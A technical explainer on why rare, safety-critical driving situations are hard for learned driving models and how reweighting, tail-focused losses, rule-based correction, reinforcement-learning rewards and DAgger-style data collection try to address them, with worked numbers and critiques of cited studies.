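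The study also tested whether the networks internally represent where a nearby vehicle will be one to four seconds later. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a specific fact from a network's internal values. More training data made these positions easier to read, but mostly for straight and uncategorised movements and much less for turns and reversing. Before collisions, the information about the other vehicle became concentrated near the car only in the last second, which Jeon and colleagues judge too late to avoid the crash. So a model can improve on average while its internal predictions remain poor when safety depends on them.

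### The curse of rarity

There are theoretical reasons to expect slow progress in the tail. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) use "curse of rarity" to mean that safety-critical events are rare in a space with very many variables. This leaves few examples to learn from, and they also argue that the dangerous examples a recording does contain can get lost among the ordinary ones during training.

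Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. An example's gradient describes how changing the parameters would change the model's error on that example. Suppose the model has nothing left to learn from ordinary examples, so their gradients point in random directions and average to zero over many batches. They still add noise to each batch, and the useful gradient from a near-collision is a small part of the total.

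An earlier version of the paper, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), states this as a theorem. Let ρ be the share of critical examples, σ₁² the variance of the gradient over all examples, and σ₂² the variance after setting the gradients of ordinary examples to zero. Under two assumptions,

σ₁² ≥ σ₂² / ρ.

If one example in a million is critical, the ordinary examples make the variance at least a million times as large without changing the average.

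Liu and Feng assume that ordinary gradients average zero and that the mean square of critical gradients is no larger than that of others. They defend the second assumption by citing the start of training, when the network's parameters are still random. But at that stage the model learns a great deal from ordinary examples, including how to brake and steer, which also helps in emergencies. Later, the gradients from ordinary examples may well average close to zero, but they would probably also be small, because the model already handles ordinary driving. Liu and Feng would need to explain why well-learned examples should keep producing large gradients.

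### Mobileye's signal-to-noise argument

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, give such a reason: ordinary driving often allows several correct actions, and a recording contains only one. Even when a model has correctly learned that drivers go left or right with equal probability, each new recording pushes it towards whichever side that driver chose. The pushes cancel out in the long run, but at any moment they leave a random disturbance.

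Their mathematical example is a network with one hidden layer. Nine-tenths of its training examples are of a common type with two equally correct labels. The rest belong to many rare cases, each with one correct label. The network learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), here making a small change to its parameters after each example. The derivation follows one parameter that the network needs for a particular rare case.

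1. The case makes up a share p of the examples, so it appears about pT times in T steps. Each appearance pushes the parameter in the same direction. The signal therefore grows as pT.
2. The common examples push it in random directions. After T random steps of equal size, the typical distance from the start is proportional to √T.
3. The inputs have d dimensions, and a random push spreads over all of them. Only about 1/√d of it acts on this parameter, so the noise grows as √(T/d).
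4. The ratio of signal to noise is pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td). For this to reach about 1, T must be at least about 1/(d·p²).

A case ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps. One factor of ten comes from the case appearing a tenth as often, and the other from the network needing ten times as many examples of it to overcome the additional noise. The table uses d = 100 and ignores the unknown constant in the formula.

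| Frequency of the case | Steps needed | Appearances of the case in those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 million | 1,000 |

To get from one case to the total error, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution whose frequencies fall as i^(−β) with rank i, where β is above 1. Suppose the network has learned every case up to rank i and none beyond it. Its remaining error ε is the combined frequency of the unlearned cases, which is proportional to i^(1−β). Expressed in terms of ε, the frequency of the case at the boundary is p ∝ ε^(β/(β−1)). Inserting this into T ∝ 1/p² and solving for the error gives

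ε ∝ T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

With β = 1.25, the exponent is 0.25/2.5 = 0.1, so halving the error takes 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) times as much data. The heavy tail would slow learning even without noise. If one appearance were enough to learn a case, T would need to grow only as 1/p, and the exponent would be twice as large.

| Zipf exponent β | Error exponent with noise | Extra data to halve the error | Extra data if one appearance were enough |
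|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 64 times | 8 times |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 32 times |

### How much of the argument carries over

The result depends heavily on the constructed example. Its rare cases can have arbitrary labels, so the network has to memorise each one separately, and learning one doesn't help with the next. In traffic, a model that has learned to brake for a mattress has probably learned something about boxes too. The worst cases for a real model are those where such experience misleads it, and nobody knows what share of the tail they make up.

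The noise estimate has limits. For a case more frequent than 1 in d, the formula gives fewer steps than the case needs to appear even once, so noise isn't the obstacle there. Most rare cases in the constructed example are less frequent than that, but far fewer might be in a large driving network, with thousands of dimensions or more. Also, in the solution Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give for their network, the hidden units for rare cases are inactive on common inputs. Once training has reached that state, common examples no longer disturb those units. The post contains no training run to show how long training takes to get there.

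Few large models use plain SGD. Baniodeh and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) reports that Adam consistently beats SGD when rare classes together make up much of the data. It also proves, for a simple dataset, that a method using only the sign of each gradient learns rare and common classes equally fast. These results answer only part of Mobileye's argument, because the proof doesn't include random sampling, and scaling up a parameter's steps enlarges the noise along with the signal.

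The evidence from language models is weaker than the post suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua credit the "Chinchilla law" with showing that error falls as T^(−α), with α below 0.1. The law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted the loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text and E is a constant. (This β has nothing to do with the Zipf exponent.) The fitted values were α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula for another collection of text and got about 0.35 for both. The exact figures are open to doubt, since *Chinchilla Scaling* found that the original fit describes the reconstructed data poorly. But 0.28 and 0.35 are both far above 0.1.

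The older fits in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) do have exponents below 0.1, about 0.076 for model size and 0.095 for data. They are this low largely because the formulas have no constant E. With Hoffmann and colleagues' values, where E is about 1.69, and without the term for model size, going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) lowers the total loss from 2.34 to 2.03. That looks like an exponent of 0.06, but the part of the loss that training can remove falls with an exponent of 0.28. Mobileye's ε can fall to zero, so 0.28 is the fairer comparison. It would correspond to a Zipf exponent of about 2.3 instead of 1.25.

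Even with the correction, no fleet could collect enough data to reduce error a hundredfold. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate that this reduction takes 10²⁰ times as much data at an exponent of 0.1. At 0.28, it takes about 14 million times as much.

Slow scaling in language may also have a different cause. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponents from measurements of how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance and how much a longer context helps to predict the next word. The formula has no free parameters and matched training results on two text collections. Mobileye's account is therefore not needed to explain slow scaling in language, the field from which Mobileye takes its evidence, though this doesn't refute the account for driving.

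Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, and its post ends by presenting the company's Meteor agent as a way around the problem. Waymo, with its large fleet, has reason to favour the opposite view. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that its larger models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But Waymo also searches for rare events in closed-loop simulation and has a separate system check every planned path, so it doesn't rely on more recordings alone. A proper test of the argument would need conditional failure rates by scenario class for different amounts of data, which neither company's post gives.

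The derivation also takes p as given, although engineers can choose what goes into the training set. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided their data into domains in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, fitted a scaling law for each, and kept adding data from the domain with the largest predicted gain. Their method beat several other selection methods with up to 80% less data. The planner's score is an average over driving rules, so the result shows that the mixture of data matters a great deal, but not how well the planner handled the rarest cases.

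### Pre-trained models on rare cases

Pre-training on text and images from outside driving also changes what a network has seen. Floods, mattresses and police officers are fairly common on the internet. If what the network learns from them transfers to driving, a case that is rare in the fleet's logs may not be new to the model.

In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) built KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenarios that includes road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at over 100 km/h. They used it to compare standard driving models with reasoning models, which are built on language models and produce a written explanation as well as a path. None of the models had trained on the dataset.

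The multi-manoeuvre score (MMS) runs from 0 to 10 and allows for more than one way of driving. A path scores up to 10 if it is similar to the expert's, up to 7 if its speed is wrong, and up to 4 if it is safe but ignores the route instruction. A path that leaves the road scores 1, and one that ends in a crash scores 0. The table also gives the distance from the expert's path.

| Model | Type | Mean MMS | Median MMS | Mean distance | Median distance |
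|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Standard | 3.29 | 3.50 | 10.90 m | 6.79 m |
| DMAD | Standard | 3.52 | 3.50 | 10.04 m | 5.51 m |
| Epona | World model | 2.74 | 2.50 | 17.67 m | 12.57 m |
| AutoVLA | Reasoning | 3.13 | 2.50 | 22.12 m | 7.92 m |
| OneVL | Reasoning | 3.91 | 3.50 | 3.70 m | 2.72 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Reasoning | 4.69 | 3.50 | 3.30 m | 2.67 m |
| Alpamayo 2 | Reasoning | 5.06 | 3.50 | 2.51 m | 1.91 m |

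Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenarios, which holds for three of the four. The exception, AutoVLA, has a lower mean score than both standard models. It also has the largest mean distance, almost three times its median, which suggests that a minority of its plans are extremely bad. Median scores hardly separate the models, since five of the seven have the same value. The models differ most clearly in distance, with much smaller means and medians for OneVL and the two Alpamayo models than for the rest.

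The written reasoning doesn't seem to be the cause. When the team removed it, the mean score rose slightly for AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models and fell slightly for OneVL, with no change larger than 0.16 points. Replacing the reasoning with nonsense hurt the Alpamayo models' performance only moderately. Broad pre-training is a plausible explanation, as are differences in driving data and model size, which the comparison doesn't control for.

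General-purpose models offer better evidence that pre-training helps. GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had no driving-specific training, yet their mean scores were 4.05, 4.18 and 3.57, all above those of the two standard models. But the study had no matching test on ordinary roads, so its results don't show whether pre-training helps especially with rare cases or makes a model better everywhere. The test is also open-loop. In a check against simulated driving, the MMS correlated at 0.59 with the closed-loop score, compared with −0.45 for distance.

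The models' planned paths often don't match their written explanations. An explanation may state that the car will slow down and steer left around a closed lane, while the planned path goes straight ahead at constant speed. Depending on the model, at least one stated action differed from the planned path in 50% to 97% of scenarios. For Alpamayo 2, the best planner, the path matched every stated action in only 14% of scenarios. These explanations could easily mislead anyone trying to find out why a car behaved as it did.

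In most models the stated action was the better one. Wagner and colleagues extracted the steering and acceleration actions from the text and converted them into paths with a simple model of vehicle motion. This raised the mean score of eight out of ten models, including AutoVLA's from 3.13 to 3.90, and cut AutoVLA's mean distance from 22 m to 9 m. It lowered the scores of both Alpamayo models by almost 0.4 points. Even the expert driver's actions scored only 5.93 after the same conversion, so short commands such as "slow down" seem to lose much of the detail in a good path, and a strong planner's path has more of that detail to lose.

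## Changing the loss and the sampling so that rare cases count

Engineers can make rare cases count for more without recording another mile. Instead of the plain average, training then minimises a weighted sum,

Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. With equal weights, this is the expected loss. Mild methods raise the weights of rare examples and fix them before training starts. Stronger methods recompute the weights during training from the losses themselves, and the strongest puts all the weight on the single worst example.

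### Oversampling

Oversampling repeats rare examples in the training set, and undersampling drops common ones. Both are easy to apply to steering, because the steering angle shows which frames are bends. Early steering networks often trained on recordings with extra bends, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that their network did better in turns after they removed some of the straight frames. But no such measurement exists for much of the tail, such as a mattress in the lane, which may not change the steering.

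*Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving with Novelty Detection* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2018) extended the idea to unlabelled features. Its network compresses each camera image into 25 numbers, called latent variables, and a second network rebuilds the image from them. Training makes one of the 25 match the curvature of the car's path, so the network can also steer. The others encode whatever helps to rebuild the image, such as the weather, the road surface or nearby vehicles.

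1. At every epoch (one pass through the training data), the program runs all images through the network and makes a histogram of each latent variable.
2. It keeps each image x with a probability proportional to Πᵢ 1/(Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ) + α), where zᵢ is the image's value for latent variable i and Q̂ᵢ(zᵢ) is the share of images with similar values.
3. The network trains on the images that remain, and the program starts again with the updated network.

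The constant α limits how strongly the method favours rare images. Suppose one image has a share of 0.2 in every histogram and another has 0.1. The rarer image is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as likely to stay when α = 0, but only about 9 times as likely when α = 1.

Amini and colleagues use 25 separate histograms because a joint one would need far too much data. Separate histograms hide rare combinations of common features. If 30% of images show night and 30% show a wet road, but only 1% show both, multiplying the two shares gives 9%, so wet nights look nine times as common as they are. The method also doesn't separate useful rare images from useless ones, so it may keep images taken through a dirty lens.

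### Reweighting and effective sample size

Reweighting multiplies the loss on rare examples without changing the training set. Suppose 30 of 100,000 examples, or 0.03%, show debris in the lane, and engineers want those examples to have 5% of the total training weight. Each debris example then counts about 167 times as much as before, and every other example counts about 5% less.

The drawback is noise, which the effective sample size measures:

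n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

This is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally steady average, assuming that all examples are about equally noisy. Here each debris example has a weight of 0.05/30 and each of the others has 0.95/99,970, so

n_eff = 1 / (0.05²/30 + 0.95²/99,970) ≈ 10,800.

The debris examples have 5% of the weight but cause about 90% of the variance of the average. Other choices give very different results.

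| Debris share of the weight | Multiplier for each debris example | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (no change) | 1 | 100,000 |
| 0.3% | 10 | 97,600 |
| 1% | 33 | 76,100 |
| 5% | 167 | 10,800 |
| 20% | 667 | 750 |
| 50% | 1,667 | 120 |

Raising the debris share tenfold adds almost no noise to the average, but at a 50% share the average is about as noisy as one over 120 examples. The network still learns from all the ordinary frames in every row, but as the share rises, its updates depend more on which 30 pieces of debris the fleet happened to record.

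Oversampling to 5% gives the same average update as reweighting to 5%, but the individual updates differ. With batches of 64 examples, reweighting leaves debris in only about one batch in 52, where it has a very large effect on the update. Oversampling puts about three debris examples of normal weight in every batch, which usually makes training steadier. Either way, the network has only 30 different debris examples to learn from, and oversampling repeats each one about 167 times in 100,000 draws.

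### Focal loss

Focal loss needs no list of rare classes, because it sets each weight from the network's own confidence. It comes from object detection, where most of the regions that a detector examines contain only background. If the network gives the correct answer a probability p, the usual loss is −log p and the focal loss is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p.

With γ = 2, focal loss keeps 1% of the usual loss for an easy example with p = 0.9 and 81% for a hard one with p = 0.1. Under the usual loss, a thousand of these easy examples total 105, against 2.3 for one hard example. Under focal loss the totals are 1.05 and 1.87, so the hard example outweighs the thousand easy ones.

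But hard examples are not always rare or important. A distant grey shape that could be a car or a van may stay at p = 0.5 throughout training and keep taking a share of the total weight. An example with a wrong label keeps almost its full loss for as long as the network gives the right answer. The formula also needs a probability for each possible answer, and Glassner and colleagues point out that it can't be applied directly to regression, where a network predicts positions in metres.

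### CVaR loss

A CVaR loss works with any kind of error, including distances. Training minimises the mean of the worst 10% of losses, say, instead of the mean of all of them. Its gradient is

∇CVaR = E[ ∇ℓ | ℓ > ν ],

where ν is the 90% quantile of the losses. This is the ordinary gradient averaged over the worst tenth, so the method is easy to program.

1. Draw a batch of examples and compute the loss on each.
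2. Find the 90% quantile of these losses.
3. Update the network using only the examples above it.

With a batch of 64, about six examples contribute to each update. The network has to process all 64 to find them, so most of the computation only serves to select examples.

Because the quantile is computed from the batch rather than the whole dataset, the method can be much milder than intended. If truly hard cases make up 1% of the data, 53% of such batches contain none. In those batches, the worst six examples are ordinary ones with slightly larger errors than the rest. Larger batches reduce this problem but need more memory.

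### The General Motors study

Glassner and colleagues, at General Motors, tested the CVaR loss in 2019 on motorway driving in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The expert driver was a rule-based program that stayed in the middle of the lane, slowed for bends and overtook parked cars, starting and finishing each manoeuvre at varying distances. The team added noise to the program's driving so that the recordings covered more positions on the road. They collected 500,000 samples and trained on 70% of them.

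The network received a front-camera image and the car's speed. It planned 1.5 seconds ahead and replanned every tenth of a second. The team placed 20 to 80 parked vehicles, 50 to 200 m apart, on test tracks that the network had not trained on. They then compared four versions.

| Version | Collisions per 100 simulated miles |
|---|---|
| Network outputs control commands directly | 183.3 |
| Network plans a path, with a mixture output | 12.7 |
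| As above, with the auxiliary task of estimating heading and distances to cars and lane lines | 0.83 |
| As above, plus one epoch of training on the worst 10% | 0 |

Training used the CVaR loss last, to fine-tune a network that already drove well. This order makes sense because early in training almost every example has a large loss, so the worst tenth may be fairly arbitrary. Images from the worst tenth included bends, overtaking and other cars, whereas randomly drawn images mostly showed a straight road.

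The drop to zero collisions in the table is weaker evidence for the CVaR loss than it appears. Planning a path and adding the auxiliary task had already removed more than 99% of the collisions. The team drove just over 480 miles in closed loop, and four collisions in 480 miles would give the rate of 0.83, so the final drop probably reflects about four collisions. The comparison also lacks a network given an extra epoch of ordinary training, which might have removed some of those collisions too. Errors on easy cases also grew slightly, as the study's CVaR curves showed.

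Corso and colleagues' pendulum test also suggests using CVaR in moderation, since performance fell when the level of caution was too high.

### Worst-group training and the maximum loss

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the average loss of whichever scenario class currently has the highest,

min over θ of max over k of Lₖ(θ).

Each class has a weight qₖ and an average loss Lₖ, and the network trains on Σₖ qₖLₖ. After every step, the program multiplies each weight by exp(ηLₖ) and rescales the weights to add up to 1, where η sets how fast they change. For example, lane following, merging and debris might have average losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.2. If they start with equal weights and η is 1, debris has 57% of the weight after one step and 78% after two. Real training uses a much smaller η, but the weight still moves to the class with the highest loss until that loss falls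 to the level of another class's.

Group DRO works poorly when the loss of the worst class can't fall. At a junction where drivers turn left or right unpredictably, even a perfect model has a high loss. Group DRO would keep giving such junctions more weight and debris less, although the network could still learn from the debris examples. Measuring how far each class is above its lowest achievable loss would solve this, but that minimum is hard to estimate. Group DRO also requires a class label for every example, and it can't find a dangerous subgroup hidden inside a large class.

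Minimising the maximum loss targets the worst single example instead of the worst class. It is equivalent to shrinking the worst share in the CVaR loss from 10% to one example. Shalev-Shwartz, who later argued in work at Mobileye that rare cases are slow to learn, proposed it with Wexler in 2016. Glassner and colleagues caution that it may be sensitive to outliers. If one recording in a million has a faulty path, training pushes the model to reproduce the fault.

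### What resampling does to easy cases

Rao and colleagues give some of the clearest figures on how much accuracy these methods lose in ordinary situations. The figures come from ETH/UCY, a collection of pedestrian recordings from five locations. The table shows the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions after 4.8 seconds, for the best of several predictions. The first three rows use the same predictor, and SAIL is Rao and colleagues' own method.

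| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 5% | Remaining 95% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.54 | 1.50 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Resampling | 2.17 | 1.52 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Reweighting | 2.47 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| SAIL | 1.69 | 1.17 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Resampling reduced the error on the hardest 1% of cases by 15%, but it didn't reduce the error on the hardest 5% as a group, and it raised the error on the remaining 95% by 58%. Reweighting reduced the error on the hardest 5% by 7%, with no measurable increase elsewhere. This doesn't prove that reweighting is the better technique, because the strength of each method depends on its settings, and milder resampling might have done as well.

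Rao and colleagues chose the hardest cases by the errors of an earlier model from the same family as the predictor in the first three rows. This choice favours any change to that predictor, but it can't explain why resampling made the easy cases so much worse.

SAIL's reported average error over all cases, 0.27 m, looks slightly too low. An error of 1.17 m on 5% of cases and 0.25 m on the rest gives an average of about 0.30 m. The 0.27 m figure matches the average that Rao and colleagues report elsewhere for the five locations, weighted equally.

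### SAIL

SAIL is designed to reduce tail errors by changing both how the network represents different movements and how much each example counts. It describes every path by three attributes.

- **Prediction error** is the distance between where the road user ended up and the closest prediction of an older model.
- **Collision risk** is the highest value of 1 divided by the time to collision with any other road user.
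- **State complexity** is a weighted sum of the largest jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the fastest change of direction.

These attributes select very different cases. Of all the cases in the top 5% by error or the top 5% by collision risk, only 1.4% were in both groups. For two random selections of that size, the figure would be about 2.6%. High error was therefore no guide to high collision risk in these recordings, at least at the extreme. A CVaR loss or focal loss that selects examples by error could miss most of the dangerous ones.

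During training, a small network uses the three attributes to choose one change to each observed path. It can simplify the path, shift it, hide some of its points or cut out a section. SAIL then uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent the original and altered paths similarly and other paths differently. This training gives the most weight to the other paths that are easiest to confuse with the original.

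After ten epochs, the program starts to sort the representations into five clusters, and it repeats the sorting every five epochs. The clusters serve as provisional classes, so nobody has to label them. Training pulls the members of a cluster together, with a weight that contains the factor

(1 − s)^η,

where s is the similarity of two members. Like focal loss, this gives little weight to pairs that the network already treats as similar. If η is 1, a pair with a similarity of 0.2 counts eight times as much as a pair with 0.9. The changing clusters are the adaptive part of the method, since a movement that looked like ordinary braking early in training may later join a different group.

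On nuScenes, SAIL's final error for the hardest 1% of cases was 1.58 m after two seconds, 28.8% below the next-best method. It mostly preserved accuracy on the easiest 95%, where its final error was 0.19 m, against 0.20 m for the best earlier method, but its mean error along the path was higher, at 0.16 m against 0.14 m.

A stricter test ranked each model's cases by that model's own errors. Over six seconds and with five predictions per case, SAIL's final error on its worst 1% was 17.2 m, 8.4% below the best competitor's. This advantage is probably closer than the first test's 29% to what a user would notice in the worst cases, although the two tests used different competitors and time spans. An error of 17 m is still far too large for planning.

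Removing any one part of SAIL made its predictions worse on both hard and easy cases. Without the training signal for the three attributes, the final error rose from 1.58 to 2.10 m on the hardest 1% of cases and from 0.19 to 0.24 m on the easiest 95%. The parts therefore seem to improve the network in general, rather than reduce tail errors by making centre errors larger.

Some of the remaining failures can't be fixed by any weighting, because the input lacks the information needed for a correct prediction. In one group, a vehicle brakes suddenly because of something hidden from view. In another, a vehicle stops at a traffic light whose colour the network doesn't receive. Giving such examples more weight could teach the network to expect sudden stops everywhere.

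### Correcting only the doubtful predictions

TraCS (Trajectory Compliance-Shaping) protects ordinary cases by leaving the trained predictor unchanged. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, apply it to predictors that output six possible paths for a road user, each with a probability. A language model first translates written traffic rules into a logic program. That program scores how well each path complies with the rules, and TraCS computes new probabilities,

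p_new ∝ p_old · c^w,

where c is the path's share of the six compliance scores. With w = 0 nothing changes, and with w = 1 the rules have their full effect. If the predictor gives 40% to a path that cuts across a junction and 30% to a legal turn, and their shares of compliance are 0.05 and 0.3, the legal turn becomes 4.5 times as likely as the other path.

The only part that needs training is a small network called the gate, which outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each scene. For each training scene, the program finds the w that would have given the lowest expected error, and the gate learns to predict it. TraCS applies the rules only when the gate's output exceeds a threshold, which the team sets separately for each predictor.

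Kohaut and colleagues tested TraCS with three predictors on 24,984 road users from Argoverse 2, a public dataset. Their main score combines the error of the most probable path with a penalty for giving it a low probability. This score averages just over 2 for all three predictors. The table shows the change in the score, and negative numbers are improvements.

| Predictor | All scenes | Worst tenth | All scenes, rules always applied | All scenes, perfect gate |
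|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo | −0.0039 | −0.044 | +0.0312 | −0.0808 |
| Polaris | −0.0061 | −0.054 | +0.0842 | −0.1199 |
| QCNet | −0.0047 | −0.088 | +0.0088 | −0.0425 |

The score hardly changed on the easier 60% to 70% of scenes, while the gain in the worst tenth was 8.9 to 18.7 times the mean gain. The mean improved by only 0.2% to 0.3%. Even in the worst tenth, a gain of 0.088 is small. It is about 4% of the average score, and a smaller share of the much higher scores in that group. For QCNet, the worst tenth accounts for more than the whole mean gain, so scores in the other nine-tenths must have become slightly worse on average.

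Selection also explains part of the pattern. The worst tenth contains the scenes where the predictor's top-ranked path was bad, and in those scenes switching to almost any other path is likely to help. When the team kept the gate's decisions but shuffled the compliance scores between scenes, all three predictors got worse on average, so the rules do contain real information. Measuring how much of the gain in the worst tenth comes from that information would require the shuffled result for the same tenth.

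The gate matters more than the rules. Without it, every predictor got worse, and a perfect gate would have produced 9 to 21 times the actual gain. A simpler gate trained on one predictor didn't reliably work for another. TraCS may also work least well in some of the most dangerous moments, such as when a driver runs a red light, because it shifts probability towards legal behaviour. The gate can prevent this shift only if it detects that the rules are a poor guide in that scene.

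### Poutine and AutoVLA

Reinforcement learning changes the loss in another way. Engineers choose a reward for the plans a model produces, so training no longer has to penalise every departure from the recorded path. Poutine and AutoVLA, two models in Waymo's 2025 challenge, both use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model generates a group of plans for the same scene, and a program gives each plan a reward rᵢ. According to *FocusDrive* (2026), which trains a driving model in this way, the advantage of plan i is

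Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ),

where r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ is its standard deviation and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Poutine's reward is the RFS, and AutoVLA's is based on the ADE. On the test set, Poutine reached an RFS of 7.99 and AutoVLA reached 7.56. Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning helps most when the reward matches the score used for evaluation. This is plausible because ADE penalises safe plans that differ from the recording.

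But most of Poutine's lead over AutoVLA existed before reinforcement learning. Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that the model scored 7.91 on the same test set before this step, so the RFS reward added only 0.08 of the 0.43 points separating the two models. HMVLM, a similar model trained without reinforcement learning, scored 7.74 and also beat AutoVLA.

The models' training data differ as well. Poutine trained on 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's unusual scenes, while AutoVLA trained on Waymo's scenes and the nuPlan and nuScenes datasets. On the validation set, leaving out the Japanese driving lowered the score of Poutine's earlier version from 8.12 to 7.95, and leaving out the automatically written scene descriptions lowered it to 7.94. Each drop was about twice the test-set gain from reinforcement learning. Comparing the rewards fairly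 would require training one model twice from the same starting point, once with each reward.

The RFS is also a weak reward in difficult scenes because it never falls below 4. Rowe and colleagues generate eight plans per scene. If one scores 9 and the others score 4, the good plan has an advantage of about 2.6 and the rest about −0.4. If all eight score 4, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the RFS, even if one plan narrowly misses a pedestrian and another hits them. A reward based on ADE has no such floor and would still be higher for plans closer to the recorded path, so combining the two might work better in the hardest scenes.

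In a separate run, the team trained on 416 of the 479 graded frames, and the score rose on the 63 held out. This is some evidence against pure memorisation, though 63 is a small sample. All these scores come from Waymo's unusual scenes, so they don't show whether the extra training changed how Poutine drives in ordinary traffic.

### When extra weight backfires

Wrong labels are the most direct danger. An invented training set of 1,000 examples shows how they affect the methods. It has 970 ordinary examples with a loss of 0.1 each, 20 rare ones with a loss of 1 each, and 10 ordinary ones with a faulty recorded path and a loss of 5 each. The table gives each group's share of the training weight.

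| Method | Ordinary | Rare | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Reweighting the rare class to 20% | 79.2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Worst-10% CVaR | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Worst-2% CVaR | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Group DRO with two classes, ordinary and rare | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Maximum loss | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Methods that select by loss amplify the mislabelled examples tenfold or more, while reweighting by class slightly reduces their influence. Group DRO ignores them here because they belong to the large ordinary class. If the ten faulty recordings were in the rare class instead, group DRO would raise their share of the weight from 1% to 33%. The table shows only the starting weights, which would change as the network learned. A sensible precaution is to check the examples with the largest losses and repair or remove the faulty ones before training on them.

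Memorisation is harder to notice because the training results look excellent. A network that sees the same 30 debris cases thousands of times may learn to brake at one particular bridge rather than for debris. The training loss on debris then falls almost to zero, and raising the weight further has little effect because examples with so little loss barely change the network. Engineers can detect this by keeping some complete encounters out of training and comparing the loss on them with the training loss. If only the training loss falls, they need new examples rather than higher weights.

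Ordinary driving can also get worse even when every label is correct, as in the General Motors study and the resampling results. One way to limit the damage is to keep the expected loss and add the CVaR loss to it,

(1 − λ) · (mean of all losses) + λ · (mean of the worst 10%),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, each of the worst examples counts 11 times as much as an ordinary one, but ordinary examples keep 45% of the total weight. Engineers can train with several values of λ and compare failure rates in the centre and the tail.

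How many more ordinary failures are acceptable in exchange for fewer rare ones depends on how much harm the rare ones still cause. In the earlier invented example, the rare class made up 0.03% of driving and a failure there did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one. If the car fails in the rare class once in 100 times, halving that rate is worthwhile even if ordinary failures become 100 times as frequent. If it fails only once in 100,000 times, a 16% increase in ordinary failures cancels the benefit of halving the rate. The best weight for rare cases therefore falls as the model improves on them, and keeping a weight that worked for one version can make the next version more dangerous.

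## Collecting and generating the missing cases

Reweighting can repeat the 30 debris examples in a recording, but it can't add new ones. To get cases that the recordings lack, engineers can let the model drive and collect the situations its own errors lead to. They can also search for and generate cases similar to known failures, or train the model in simulation against other road users designed to make it fail.

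### How small errors leave the recorded data

Small steering errors can move a car into positions that rarely appear in recordings of careful driving. The model's next error is likely to be larger there and to move the car farther off course.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an upper limit on the number of mistakes a model trained by imitation can make. If the model makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert meets, and a drive lasts T steps, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can affect. At ten decisions per second, a minute of driving has 600 steps. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the model would make an average of 0.06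 mistakes in that minute if errors never affected later inputs, but the limit is 36 when they do.

Some problems show this quadratic growth, but in driving the growth is often slower because a car slightly off course can steer back. If a single mistake adds a cost of at most u when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the limit becomes uTε. For example, if u = 10 because the expert needs ten steps to return to the lane centre, the limit is 0.6 instead of 36. But ε must now be the error rate in the situations that the model itself reaches, which training on expert recordings doesn't control.

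### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects expert labels in exactly those situations.

1. An expert drives, and the network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives, and a program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action they would have taken in each of these situations.
4. The program adds the new examples to all the earlier ones and trains the network again.
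5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, the engineers keep the version that does best in validation.

If the network has drifted a metre to the right and keeps going straight, the expert labels that situation "steer left". The expert can share control during the early rounds, because a poor network soon reaches situations that a better one would never see. Ross and colleagues report that the simplest version, in which the expert drives only in the first round, often works best.

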